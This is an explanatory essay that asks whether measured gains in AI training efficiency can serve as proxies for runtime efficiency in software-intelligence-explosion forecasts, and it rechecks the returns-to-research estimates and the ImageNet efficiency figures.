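# Can gains in AI training efficiency stand in for gains in runtime efficiency?

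## What are training efficiency and runtime efficiency, and why does the difference matter?

Training efficiency measures how little computation it takes to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that reaches a given level of performance. Runtime efficiency measures how little computation it takes to run that system. Better algorithms can raise either one, and researchers have measured training efficiency far more often.

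The gap in measurement matters for one family of forecasts. Some analysts expect AI systems to take over the work of AI researchers, and they ask whether progress could then drive further progress even if nobody added more computer chips. In their models, the answer depends on how fast research reduces the compute needed to run AI, but most of the figures they use describe how fast it reduces the compute needed to train AI.

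### One model, two bills

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that determine the model's output for a given input. During training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, says that pre-training, the first stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

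Running the model, also known as inference, happens after training, each time someone asks it a question or gives it a task. The weights stay fixed, and the chips only calculate an output from the input. A single answer costs almost nothing compared with the training run. But the developer pays for training once per model and for inference with every use, so the total cost of inference grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. It has also grown because newer "reasoning" systems work through many intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more calculation per question.

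Training and running a model both use compute, the amount of calculation a computer does, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. Large developers now devote similar amounts of compute to research and development (R&D), which includes training, and to inference, which is running the models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, whereas R&D had taken the larger share in 2024. From press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, but it describes those numbers as somewhat speculative. R&D covers many experiments as well as final training runs, which made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, by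 Epoch AI's estimate.

### Measuring the two efficiencies

Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance, such as a set score on a standard test. Runtime efficiency is how little compute a trained model uses to do a fixed amount of work at a fixed level of performance. In either case, halving the compute doubles the efficiency.

Both definitions hold performance fixed. If a new model takes ten times the compute and does a better job, we can't tell whether it is more efficient than the old one until we compare them at the same level of performance. Runtime comparisons must also hold the amount of work fixed, because a small model may use less compute per word but more per solved problem if it needs many more words to get there. Both definitions count calculations rather than money. Prices for AI services fall because of cheaper chips as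 well as better software, so they overstate gains in runtime efficiency unless the hardware gains are removed.

If efficiency improves by a factor of F over T months, it has doubled log₂F times. Its doubling time is therefore T / log₂F months, and its yearly improvement factor is F raised to the power 12/T.

In an invented example, training a model to 90% on some test took 800 units of compute at the start and 100 units two years later. Training efficiency improved by a factor of 8, which is three doublings in 24 months, or a doubling time of 8 months. The yearly factor is the square root of 8, about 2.8. Economists usually prefer the continuous growth rate, found by taking the natural logarithm of the total factor and dividing by the number of years, which here gives 1.04 per year. Over the same two years, the compute a model needed to answer the test's questions at 90% fell from 40 units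 to 10. Runtime efficiency therefore improved by a factor of 4, with a doubling time of 12 months and a growth rate of 0.69 per year.

The rate ratio is the growth rate of runtime efficiency divided by that of training efficiency, which is 0.67 in this example. Dividing the training doubling time by the runtime doubling time gives the same answer (8 / 12), but dividing the yearly factors does not, so they are the wrong figures to compare. If the rate ratio were 1, training figures would be a perfect stand-in for runtime figures. At 0.67, using the training rate in place of the runtime rate would overstate the rate of runtime progress by half.

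### How fixed chips could hold more researchers

A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI improves AI software, while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025) make the best-known recent version of the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Their argument starts when AI systems can do every task in AI research. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips used to train the model can afterwards run many copies at once, probably hundreds of thousands at the model sizes of early 2025. These copies do research, and some of that research yields software that lets the same chips run more copies. With more copies, research goes faster.

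No step in this loop requires manufacturing new hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) stress in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a better model can join the research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years to make and install. They also report that AI systems at Anthropic did 1% of the R&D work on their own in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people supervising only in broad outline. That is progress towards the loop's starting condition, but well short of full automation. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

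An estimate of how many AI researchers OpenAI could run shows where efficiency enters the loop. Chan and colleagues put the capacity of OpenAI's chips at about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as current ones. That may be too optimistic, since the first systems to match experts might do so only by generating many more tokens.

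Both numbers in that division describe running the model, and neither includes the compute used to train it. Halving the compute per token doubles the number of tokens the chips produce, and halving the tokens needed for a day of work doubles the number of researchers that the same output supports. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the relation as L = CA, where L is the amount of AI labour, C the compute devoted to research and A the computational efficiency of the AI. Ord adds that a model built this way describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, because the number of workers grows but their intelligence does not. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares this to population growth, since with a fixed stock of chips, only gains in runtime efficiency add to the number of automated researchers.

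Suppose instead that research halved the compute needed to train a model and left the compute needed to run it unchanged. Each copy would use as much of the chips as before. The developer could run more copies by moving chips from training to inference, but only up to a point. If R&D and inference each use half of the compute, as at OpenAI in 2025, moving all of it to inference would double the number of copies once and leave no compute for the experiments that the copies are supposed to be doing. A loop needs repeated doublings, which a one-off reallocation can't provide.

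Developers can also use the training compute they save to train a more capable model. Its copies may be better researchers, but converting that gain into an equivalent number of ordinary researchers requires a further assumption.

### Returns to research and the threshold at 1

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which works against the loop because each further doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the work required for each doubling.

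Eth and Davidson show this with a simple model. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, where a paper stands for a unit of progress. Papers reduce the computing power needed to run each AI but don't make the AIs better researchers. Each doubling of efficiency therefore doubles the number of AIs that fit on the chips. In one version, each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, then 6, then 18). In the other, it takes only one and a half times as many.

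| Doubling of runtime efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers it takes, steep version | Months | Papers it takes, gentle version | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both versions. In the steep version, the number of papers needed for each doubling triples while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last and progress fades. In the gentle version, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. These shrinking intervals add up to no more than 8 months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress eventually, and Ord treats such infinities as a sign that something outside the model must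 take over first.

The two outcomes differ because of the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times an efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the steep version, the running total of papers grows by a factor approaching 3 with each doubling of efficiency, so *r* is about 0.63. In the gentle version, that factor approaches 1.5, so *r* is about 1.7. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Efficiency therefore doubles at a steady pace when *r* is exactly 1, faster and faster when *r* is above 1, and more and more slowly when *r* is below 1.

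AI software can keep improving even as its progress slows. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Those five doublings would make AI software about thirty times better within a year.

The same threshold comes out of the equation that most of this literature borrows from the economics of growth. Chan and colleagues write it as dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ. Here A is the quality of the software and E the amount of research labour. The exponent λ expresses how far extra researchers add to progress when they work side by side, and β expresses how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and A is runtime efficiency, then E is proportional to A. Put that into the equation and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is greater than β. Since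 *r* in this notation is λ/β, the condition is again that *r* exceeds 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same place but otherwise takes different values.)

### The mismatch

The derivation assumes that the A that gets harder to improve, at a pace described by β, is the same A that determines the number of researchers. An analyst who estimates λ and β from the history of training efficiency, and then lets the workforce grow in proportion to A, is using A to mean training efficiency in the first step and runtime efficiency in the second. The result is still valid if the two respond to research in the same way. Otherwise, the *r* in the forecast describes a different feedback loop from the one being forecast.

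Most of the literature uses training efficiency in place of runtime efficiency. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the computer-vision estimate they rely on measures training efficiency, while their own simple model concerns runtime efficiency, so the estimate does not translate directly into a condition for an explosion. They find some reassurance in image recognition, where the two efficiencies had similar doubling times, 16 months for training and 15 for running. Eighteen months later, Chan and colleagues, including both Eth and Davidson, write that existing estimates of *r* for AI research still use training efficiency and that nobody knows how similar the returns would be for runtime efficiency.

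Tadepalli tried to use the runtime rate directly, but the best available measurement covered only a small set of openly downloadable models over a short period, so Tadepalli pooled it with three estimates from training to make the result more stable. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the resulting simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The forecasts are therefore most sensitive to a rate that few studies have measured directly, and forecasters usually substitute a rate measured on training.

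## How are returns to research estimated, and why was training efficiency used?

Analysts can't yet observe fully automated AI research, so they estimate *r* from the past work of human researchers. They need to know how fast a given kind of software became more efficient and how fast the research effort behind it grew. Most of the published values come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which compares statistical methods for estimating *r*.

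### From growth rates to returns

Erdil and colleagues use the growth equation from the previous section, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies. They write it as

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is efficiency, I is human research effort (in place of the automated labour E) and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The left side is the growth rate of A.

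Suppose that effort and efficiency both grow exponentially. The left side is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, which means that the growth of I^λ has to offset the growth of A^β exactly. If effort grows at the rate g_I and efficiency at the rate g_A, this requires λ g_I = β g_A, and therefore

*r* = λ/β = g_A / g_I

*r* is the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of efficiency. If the number of researchers doubles every 13 months and efficiency doubles every 9 months, *r* is about 1.4.

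Erdil and colleagues call this division the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates, because it can be very inaccurate when growth is uneven. In their example, the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, grew by 55% a year and the effort behind it by 23% a year, so the naive *r* is 2.4. For a more careful estimate, they added random noise and sudden jumps to the equation and found the values of β and λ that best explained 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency. This gave an *r* of 0.83.

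Most areas of software don't have such detailed records. For computer vision and three other areas, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, while the equation has three unknowns and needs at least four measurements of A. They therefore used Bayesian inference, which combines prior assumptions with data. They started with deliberately loose assumptions, with a 90% range for *r* from 0.03 to 37.5, then gave more weight to parameter values that made the observed progress likely, given the growth in research effort. For computer vision, this single observation narrowed the 90% range to 0.8–2.4.

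To measure effort in these four areas, they used OpenAlex, a database of research publications, to count the people who had published papers on each subject. Researchers counted towards computer vision if they had published work that OpenAlex classed under both "computer vision" and "deep learning". For chess, they used the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, the platform where Stockfish's developers test proposed changes.

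### The published values

Eth and Davidson cite all five results. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, except for chess.

| Area | Growth in efficiency | Measure of effort | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
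| Satisfiability solvers | Doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | Doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year, 2013–2024 | Tests | 0.8 | Standard error 0.15 |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, for instance to play video games. A satisfiability solver looks for a way to make a long logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints.

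A field can have a high *r* even if its efficiency improves slowly. Satisfiability solvers have the highest *r* in the table, although their efficiency doubled far more slowly than that of computer vision. Their *r* is high because the number of authors also grew slowly, doubling about every eight years, compared with about every 13 months for computer vision. These author doubling times come from multiplying each naive estimate by the efficiency doubling time.

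The solver figure also has the weakest source. A paper's abstract reported that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues combined this with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware. The solver figure was therefore inferred rather than measured directly.

With so little data, the separate values of λ and β are much less informative than their ratio. The central estimate of λ for computer vision is 1.41, which would imply that doubling the number of researchers overnight makes progress 2.7 times as fast. One would expect progress to less than double, since researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. But the range for λ runs from 0.3 to 6.0, so the data hardly constrain it. The estimates also depend on the prior assumptions. For linear programming, the naive method gives 1.5 and the Bayesian method gives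 1.1, partly because the Bayesian method tends to attribute slow progress to diminishing returns.

### Problems with the data

A count of the research effort behind chess programs could include only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone who works on game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count often grows faster in a young field because it starts from a lower base, and faster growth in effort means a lower *r*. In most areas, the data aren't enough to determine which count is right. Even with 66 years of data on US productivity, they could not show at the usual level of significance that the standard count of researchers had any effect on progress. They could show an effect for chess, although developers may also have run more tests whenever progress looked promising, which would distort the estimate.

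Epoch AI revisited these estimates in November 2025, this time counting papers, and added language models. It estimated *r* at 1.89 for language models (90% range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Epoch AI considered both the input and output data seriously flawed, which weakens the otherwise strong support for an explosion from the language model range, which is entirely above 1. The language model estimate is the more relevant one because language models are the most likely basis for automated researchers.

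Measuring research input by counting language papers leaves out ideas that came from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses shortcuts between layers called residual connections, which draw heavily on computer vision research. If academic research as a whole grew more slowly than research on language models, a broader count would give a higher *r*. But adding every vision paper would include a lot of work that never helped language models.

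Epoch AI also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year and compute at 1.3, while training efficiency for language models grew at about 1.1. Epoch AI gave compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, so total effort grew at about 1.15 a year. This makes *r* for language models about 0.96, compared with nearly 2 when effort is measured by counting papers.

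The weight on compute also matters because compute stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. If only labour grows, and labour has a weight of one-third, research effort rises much more slowly than the number of AI researchers. In the simplest version of this model, the relevant *r* is a third of the estimate, which would lower the figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and put all of Epoch AI's estimates below 1. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic because they expect automated researchers to design better experiments and learn more from small ones.

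The output data consist of one average growth rate for each area, so the method has to assume that progress was steady, but the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain might come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. In that case, growth in compute produced some of the gains that analysts have credited to research, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips might not be able to repeat them.

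### Some estimates already describe running

The computer vision series measures training efficiency. The reinforcement learning series also concerns training, but it measures sample efficiency, which is how little experience a system needs to reach a given score. Sample efficiency can improve without compute falling by the same factor.

The chess series instead measures runtime efficiency. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in Stockfish's playing strength into the extra running time that would have produced the same gains, counting about 99 points on the Elo rating scale as one doubling. The series doesn't account for training the small neural network that Stockfish has used to judge positions since 2020.

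Satisfiability solvers and linear programming software have no training stage in the usual sense. People write an algorithm and a computer runs it, so better algorithms reduce the computation needed per problem. These two areas and chess therefore provide direct estimates of runtime returns, with central values of 3.5 for satisfiability solvers, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for chess.

Eth and Davidson also estimate *r* for algorithms in general, citing an analysis in which the median rate of improvement on very large problems was 28% a year. US programming employment and the number of US computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. They advise readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate, because the growth in the number of US programmers may have little to do with how much work went into a particular algorithm.

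Of the direct estimates, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the 2024 results, puts the most weight on chess because it has the best data. It acknowledges that neither the vision series nor the reinforcement learning series exactly fits the model of automated research. The chess estimate is below 1, but by little more than one standard error, so it is weak evidence against an explosion. Eth and Davidson regard computer vision as more relevant because it uses deep learning, the method behind current AI. They say these chess programs do not depend on deep learning, but this is at best partly true of Stockfish since 2020.

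Unlike the other areas, chess has the disadvantage that its measure of effort is the number of computer tests. With a fixed stock of chips, a larger workforce couldn't run more tests unless each test needed less compute. An *r* of 0.8 per doubling of tests may therefore be a poor guide to the return to extra researchers. The direct estimates also differ by a factor of four, so it is hard to guess the runtime returns for language models from them.

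### Eth and Davidson's argument for the substitution

Eth and Davidson needed an estimate for AI of the modern kind, and most of the studies they found had measured training. They therefore argue that the vision result can serve for running as well. Their argument, which they put mostly in footnotes, has these steps:

1. In computer vision, *r* for training efficiency is probably above 1, with a central estimate of 1.4.
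2. Runtime efficiency and training efficiency grow at similar rates.
3. The value of *r* is therefore likely to be similar for the two.
4. So if *r* is above 1 for training, it is also above 1 for running, which is enough for a software intelligence explosion once AI does all the research.

The paper supports its claim that training and runtime efficiency improve at similar rates with OpenAI's measurements for image recognition. It also argues that many techniques reduce the compute needed for both training and running models, while the rest favour one or the other. It suggests that more capable models could make up for somewhat slower gains in runtime efficiency.

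They conclude that *r* above 1 for training is a "rough indicator" of a likely explosion. They say that converting between the two efficiencies "isn't trivial", and they treat the step from similar growth rates to similar returns as hypothetical. They also call for more research on how the two efficiencies relate and how much each would matter for automated AI research.

Their overall best guess for *r* is between 1 and 4, which is higher than the vision estimate alone would suggest. They allow up to a doubling for gains beyond better training algorithms, such as those from fine-tuning and software that lets models produce tokens faster, and possibly another doubling for new capabilities. To support the first doubling, they cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after training were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about as much as better algorithms.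 That estimate is also measured in training compute, so it doesn't show how much less compute the models needed to run.

According to Epoch AI's November 2025 analysis, if A is runtime efficiency, the equation for the feedback loop holds exactly. If A is training efficiency, the equation holds only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to effective training compute. For example, a model trained with twice the effective compute would have to be worth twice as many researchers. Training efficiency could then drive the loop even if running costs never fell, but nobody has established that a model's research value rises in proportion to effective training compute.

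*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures algorithmic progress by training efficiency alone, but unlike some other work, it doesn't use training efficiency as a substitute for runtime efficiency. In its model, better algorithms make the next AI system more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms. Training efficiency is the right quantity for that loop. The compute used to run AI researchers enters the model separately, as a possible bottleneck.

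Other models use a single number for software efficiency in both training and runtime. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, allows for 6 to 16 tenfold gains in efficiency after full automation. It counts each tenfold gain as a year of AI progress, because effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year. GATE, a 2025 economic model of AI automation, also uses a single level of software efficiency. This keeps a model simple, but it assumes a rate ratio of exactly 1.

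### An identity that links the two returns

Eth and Davidson's step from similar growth rates to similar returns can be made exact. Suppose that the same researchers raise training efficiency at the rate g_train and runtime efficiency at the rate g_run, while their total effort grows at the rate g_I. The two returns are

*r*_train = g_train / g_I  and  *r*_run = g_run / g_I

Dividing the second by the first removes g_I, which leaves

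*r*_run = *r*_train × (g_run / g_train)

The returns to research on runtime efficiency equal the returns on training efficiency multiplied by the rate ratio, which is the growth rate of runtime efficiency divided by that of training efficiency. If the same research effort produced both gains, an analyst can convert between the two returns without knowing how fast that effort grew.

The result doesn't depend on the naive method. Let T be training efficiency and R runtime efficiency, and let the rate ratio have a constant value k, so that R = T^k in suitable units. T follows the growth equation, so its growth rate is θ T^(−β) I^λ. The growth rate of R is k times as large:

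k θ T^(−β) I^λ = k θ R^(−β/k) I^λ

This has the same form as the original equation. The exponent on effort is still λ, but the exponent for how quickly progress gets harder is now β/k instead of β. The returns for runtime efficiency are therefore λ/(β/k), or k times the returns for training efficiency. Tadepalli's formula for efficiency returns, λη/β, has a similar term, η, which is the percentage gain in runtime efficiency from a 1% gain in the level of AI technology. If that level is measured by training efficiency, η is the rate ratio.

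With a training *r* of 1.4, runtime *r* stays above 1 as long as runtime efficiency grows at least 71% as fast as training efficiency. With Epoch AI's estimate of 1.89 for language models, 53% would be enough. But these are central estimates, and at the lower end of the range for vision, where training *r* is 0.8, runtime efficiency would have to grow 25% faster than training efficiency for runtime *r* to reach 1.

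The identity fails if separate teams work on the two problems and the teams grow at different rates. In a hypothetical case, training efficiency and runtime efficiency both double every year, but the number of people working on training efficiency doubles every two years, while the number working on runtime efficiency doubles every year. The rate ratio is 1, but *r* is 2 for training and 1 for runtime. The formula then needs another factor, the growth rate of effort on training divided by that of effort on runtime. A fixed division of labour wouldn't affect the identity, since only growth rates matter. But Erdil and colleagues' author counts include everyone who published on a subject, whatever they were trying to improve, so the counts can't be used to tell whether the division changed.

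The past ratio of the two rates may also not hold in the future. If researchers exhaust the techniques for improving runtime efficiency sooner than those for improving training efficiency, k will fall, and an estimate based on the old ratio will be too high.

The growth rates also need to come from compatible measurements, and in the vision argument they don't. The estimate of 1.4 uses a 9-month doubling time for training efficiency, but the claim that training and runtime efficiency grow at similar rates uses OpenAI's doubling times of 16 months for training and 15 for running. Since the number of vision authors doubled about every 13 months, OpenAI's figures give a naive *r* of about 0.8 for training and 0.9 for running. Using the 9-month figure for training raises the training value to 1.4 but lowers the ratio of runtime growth to training growth to 0.6, so the runtime value is still about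 0.9. This calculation is rough because OpenAI's runtime figure covers only 2012 to 2017, and the number of authors may have grown at a different rate in those years. Even so, the measurements that Eth and Davidson cite as reassurance point to a runtime *r* slightly below 1.

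## What do the image-recognition figures show?

Eth and Davidson's claim that training and runtime efficiency improve at similar rates depends on one OpenAI study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown tracked training efficiency across 16 image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019. They also made two brief comparisons of runtime efficiency, one of which is the source of the 15-month doubling time.

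### How much cheaper training became

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its standard test, a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown used its top-5 accuracy, 79.1%, as their fixed level of performance. This means that for 79.1% of the photographs, the right category was one of the network's five best guesses.

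A network trains by going through the same 1.28 million photographs again and again, so

training compute = passes over the data × photographs per pass × compute per photograph

AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per photograph. The most efficient network in the study, EfficientNet-b0, matched it after only 4 passes at 0.39 billion operations. EfficientNet-b0 is the smallest of a family that Tan and Le introduced in *EfficientNet* (2019). These counts cover only the forward calculation, from photograph to answer. Training also works backwards through the network to work out how to adjust each weight, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward calculation. Tripling the forward totals gives about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet and 6.0 × 10^15 for EfficientNet-b0.

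The compute needed to train a model to AlexNet's level fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, and Hernandez and Brown give a doubling time of 16 months for training efficiency. Over the same period, Moore's law (here, the rule of thumb that hardware gets twice as cost-effective every two years) would have cut the cost of training by a factor of 11. Hernandez and Brown found even faster gains in training efficiency on other tasks, such as a factor of 61 in three years for English–French translation, but didn't compare runtime efficiency on those tasks.

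The number of passes depends on how one runs the experiment. Hernandez and Brown trained most of the networks themselves, using public re-implementations. For every network except AlexNet, they smoothed the schedule that controls how much each training step changes the weights, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet had come within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 passes. If its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, with a doubling time of 17 months. But nobody had tuned the later networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly, which makes the 44-fold figure too low. None of this affects the runtime comparisons, because the computation needed to run a network doesn't depend on how many passes it took to train.

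### The evidence on running

Hernandez and Brown concentrated on training because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what the systems cost to run. They describe their look at inference as shallow. It consists of these comparisons:

- ShuffleNet, a network designed for phones, matched AlexNet with 18 times less compute per photograph five years later (a 15-month doubling time).
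- EfficientNet-b0 matched ResNet-50, a popular and more accurate network from 2015, with 10 times less compute per photograph three and a half years later (a 13-month doubling time).

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" reports a tenfold gain in four years for training to ResNet-50's level, with a doubling time of 17 months. It concludes that training and runtime efficiency "might improve at somewhat similar rates", but warns that "we have many fewer points across time and domains for inference". Each runtime figure has only two points, one at the start and one at the end.

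OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency*, a summary for a wider audience, mentions only the ShuffleNet comparison. It says cheaper inference matters mostly for economic reasons rather than for its effect on future research, but the effect on research is what matters for a software intelligence explosion.

Recalculating the doubling times from the published factors and periods gives slightly different results:

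| Level of performance | Activity | Gain | Period | Published doubling time (months) | Recalculated (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Training | 44× | 7 years | 16 | 15.4 |
| AlexNet | Running | 18× | 5 years | 15 | 14.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Training | 10× | 4 years | 17 | 14.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Running | 10× | 3.5 years | 13 | 12.6 |

For AlexNet, the differences are small. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020) publicly lists the record-holding networks and their publication dates. A trend line through all six record-holders gives 15.8 months for training, which may be the source of the published 16. ShuffleNet appeared 61 months after AlexNet rather than exactly 60, which raises the runtime figure to 14.6.

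The ResNet-50 training figure has a bigger problem, since a tenfold gain in four years implies a doubling time of 14 months, not 17. The underlying numbers suggest that the gain was about sevenfold. ResNet-50 took 3.86 billion operations per photograph and presumably needed all 90 passes, because the target was its final accuracy. EfficientNet-b1, the next size up from b0, took 71 passes at 0.70 billion operations per photograph. The ratio is 7.0, which over four years does give a doubling time of 17 months. But the two networks are only three and a half years apart, which is the gap correctly used in the runtime comparison. With both corrections, training efficiency at this level of accuracy doubled every 15 months, compared with every 12.6 months for runtime efficiency.

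At AlexNet's level, the training and runtime figures also cover different periods. The training series continues to 2019, while the runtime comparison stops in July 2017. By July 2017, training efficiency had increased 21-fold, doubling every 13.9 months. Over the same five years, runtime efficiency grew at about 0.95 times the rate of training efficiency, although the published doubling times of 16 months for training and 15 months for runtime suggest that runtime efficiency grew faster.

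### Different networks behind the two rates

These rates compare the cheapest known network to train with the cheapest known network to run, which need not be the same network. Hernandez and Brown also split each training gain into fewer passes over the data and less compute per pass. The compute per pass is proportional to the cost of running the same network, because every pass runs it forwards on each photograph and then works backwards at a fixed multiple of that cost. For any one network, then,

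training gain = reduction in passes × runtime gain

The table shows the paper's split for each network that held the training record. The last column is calculated from the paper's data and gives what the rate ratio would have been if the same network had supplied both figures.

| Network | Published | Reduction in passes | Reduction in compute per pass | Training gain | Rate ratio for this network |
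| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | Sept 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× | −0.7 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× | 0.1 |
| ShuffleNet (standard) | July 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× | 0.6 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× | 0.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× | 0.2 |

GoogLeNet took 4.3 times less compute to train than AlexNet, but 2.6 times as much to run. EfficientNet-b0 reduced training compute by a factor of 44 relative to AlexNet, but runtime compute by only a factor of two. A developer who always switched to the network that took the least compute to train would have moved from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet-b0 in 2019. Training would then have taken almost half as much compute, but running the network would have taken 2.8 times as much.

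The standard ShuffleNet in this table ran with 5.5 times less compute than AlexNet; the 18-fold figure comes from a narrower version of the same design. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested several widths in *ShuffleNet*, and halving the width cut the compute to roughly a quarter. The half-width version took 38 million operations per photograph, against AlexNet's 720 million. Its best guess was wrong for 41.6% of photographs, slightly better than AlexNet's 42.8%. The standard version took 140 million operations and had an error rate of only 32.4% after full training. That made it much more accurate than AlexNet, but Hernandez and Brown counted only the 24 training passes it needed to match AlexNet.

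The half-width version probably took more compute to train to AlexNet's level than the standard one. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks for 300,000 steps of 1,024 photographs, or about 240 passes over the data. At 38 million operations per photograph, 240 passes would take 2.7 times as much compute as the standard version's 24 passes at 140 million. This is an upper limit, since the half-width version may have matched AlexNet before the end. If it did need all 240 passes, AlexNet took only 7.6 times as much compute to train as the half-width version, compared with 21 times as much as the standard version.

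The figures at ResNet-50's level have a similar mismatch, because the runtime figure comes from EfficientNet-b0 and the training figure from EfficientNet-b1. EfficientNet-b1 takes 5.9 times less compute to run than ResNet-50, which means runtime efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every 13. When both figures come from EfficientNet-b1, runtime efficiency grew slightly more slowly than training efficiency.

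Using the best network for each purpose is defensible, because a developer with a fixed stock of chips who wants to run as many AI researchers as possible could choose the network that needs the least compute to run and accept using more compute to train it. The single-network ratios also somewhat understate the runtime gain, because EfficientNet-b0 is larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet's accuracy. A smaller network of the same design would presumably have needed less compute to run. The two ShuffleNets support Eth and Davidson to some extent, since one design produced both the 21-fold training gain and the 18-fold runtime gain, though at different widths.

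But the ratios for individual networks show that not every advance cut training compute and runtime compute by about the same amount. GoogLeNet and EfficientNet-b0 got most of their training gains from learning in fewer passes over the data, which did not reduce the compute needed to run them. The doubling times are therefore similar partly because separate advances happened to add up to similar totals over a few years. This makes the similarity weaker evidence about other fields than it would be if the same advances had produced both gains.

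The runtime total also depends heavily on the end date. MobileNet appeared in April 2017, less than three months before ShuffleNet. Of the MobileNets that beat AlexNet in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the most efficient took 149 million operations per photograph, a gain of less than fivefold. If the period had ended with MobileNet, the runtime doubling time would have been about 26 months. For training, the same change would have raised the doubling time only from 14 months to 17.

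### Fewer operations and faster chips

All of these runtime gains are measured in operations, but a network with fewer operations isn't always faster by the same factor. Zhang and colleagues timed the half-width ShuffleNet on a phone chip and found it about 13 times faster than AlexNet (12 to 14 times, depending on image size), although it needed roughly 18 times fewer operations. They attribute the gap to memory access and other overheads, and found that cutting the operations to a quarter usually made a network only 2.6 times as fast. The variant they timed ran better on the phone but, with 43.2% errors, was slightly less accurate than AlexNet.

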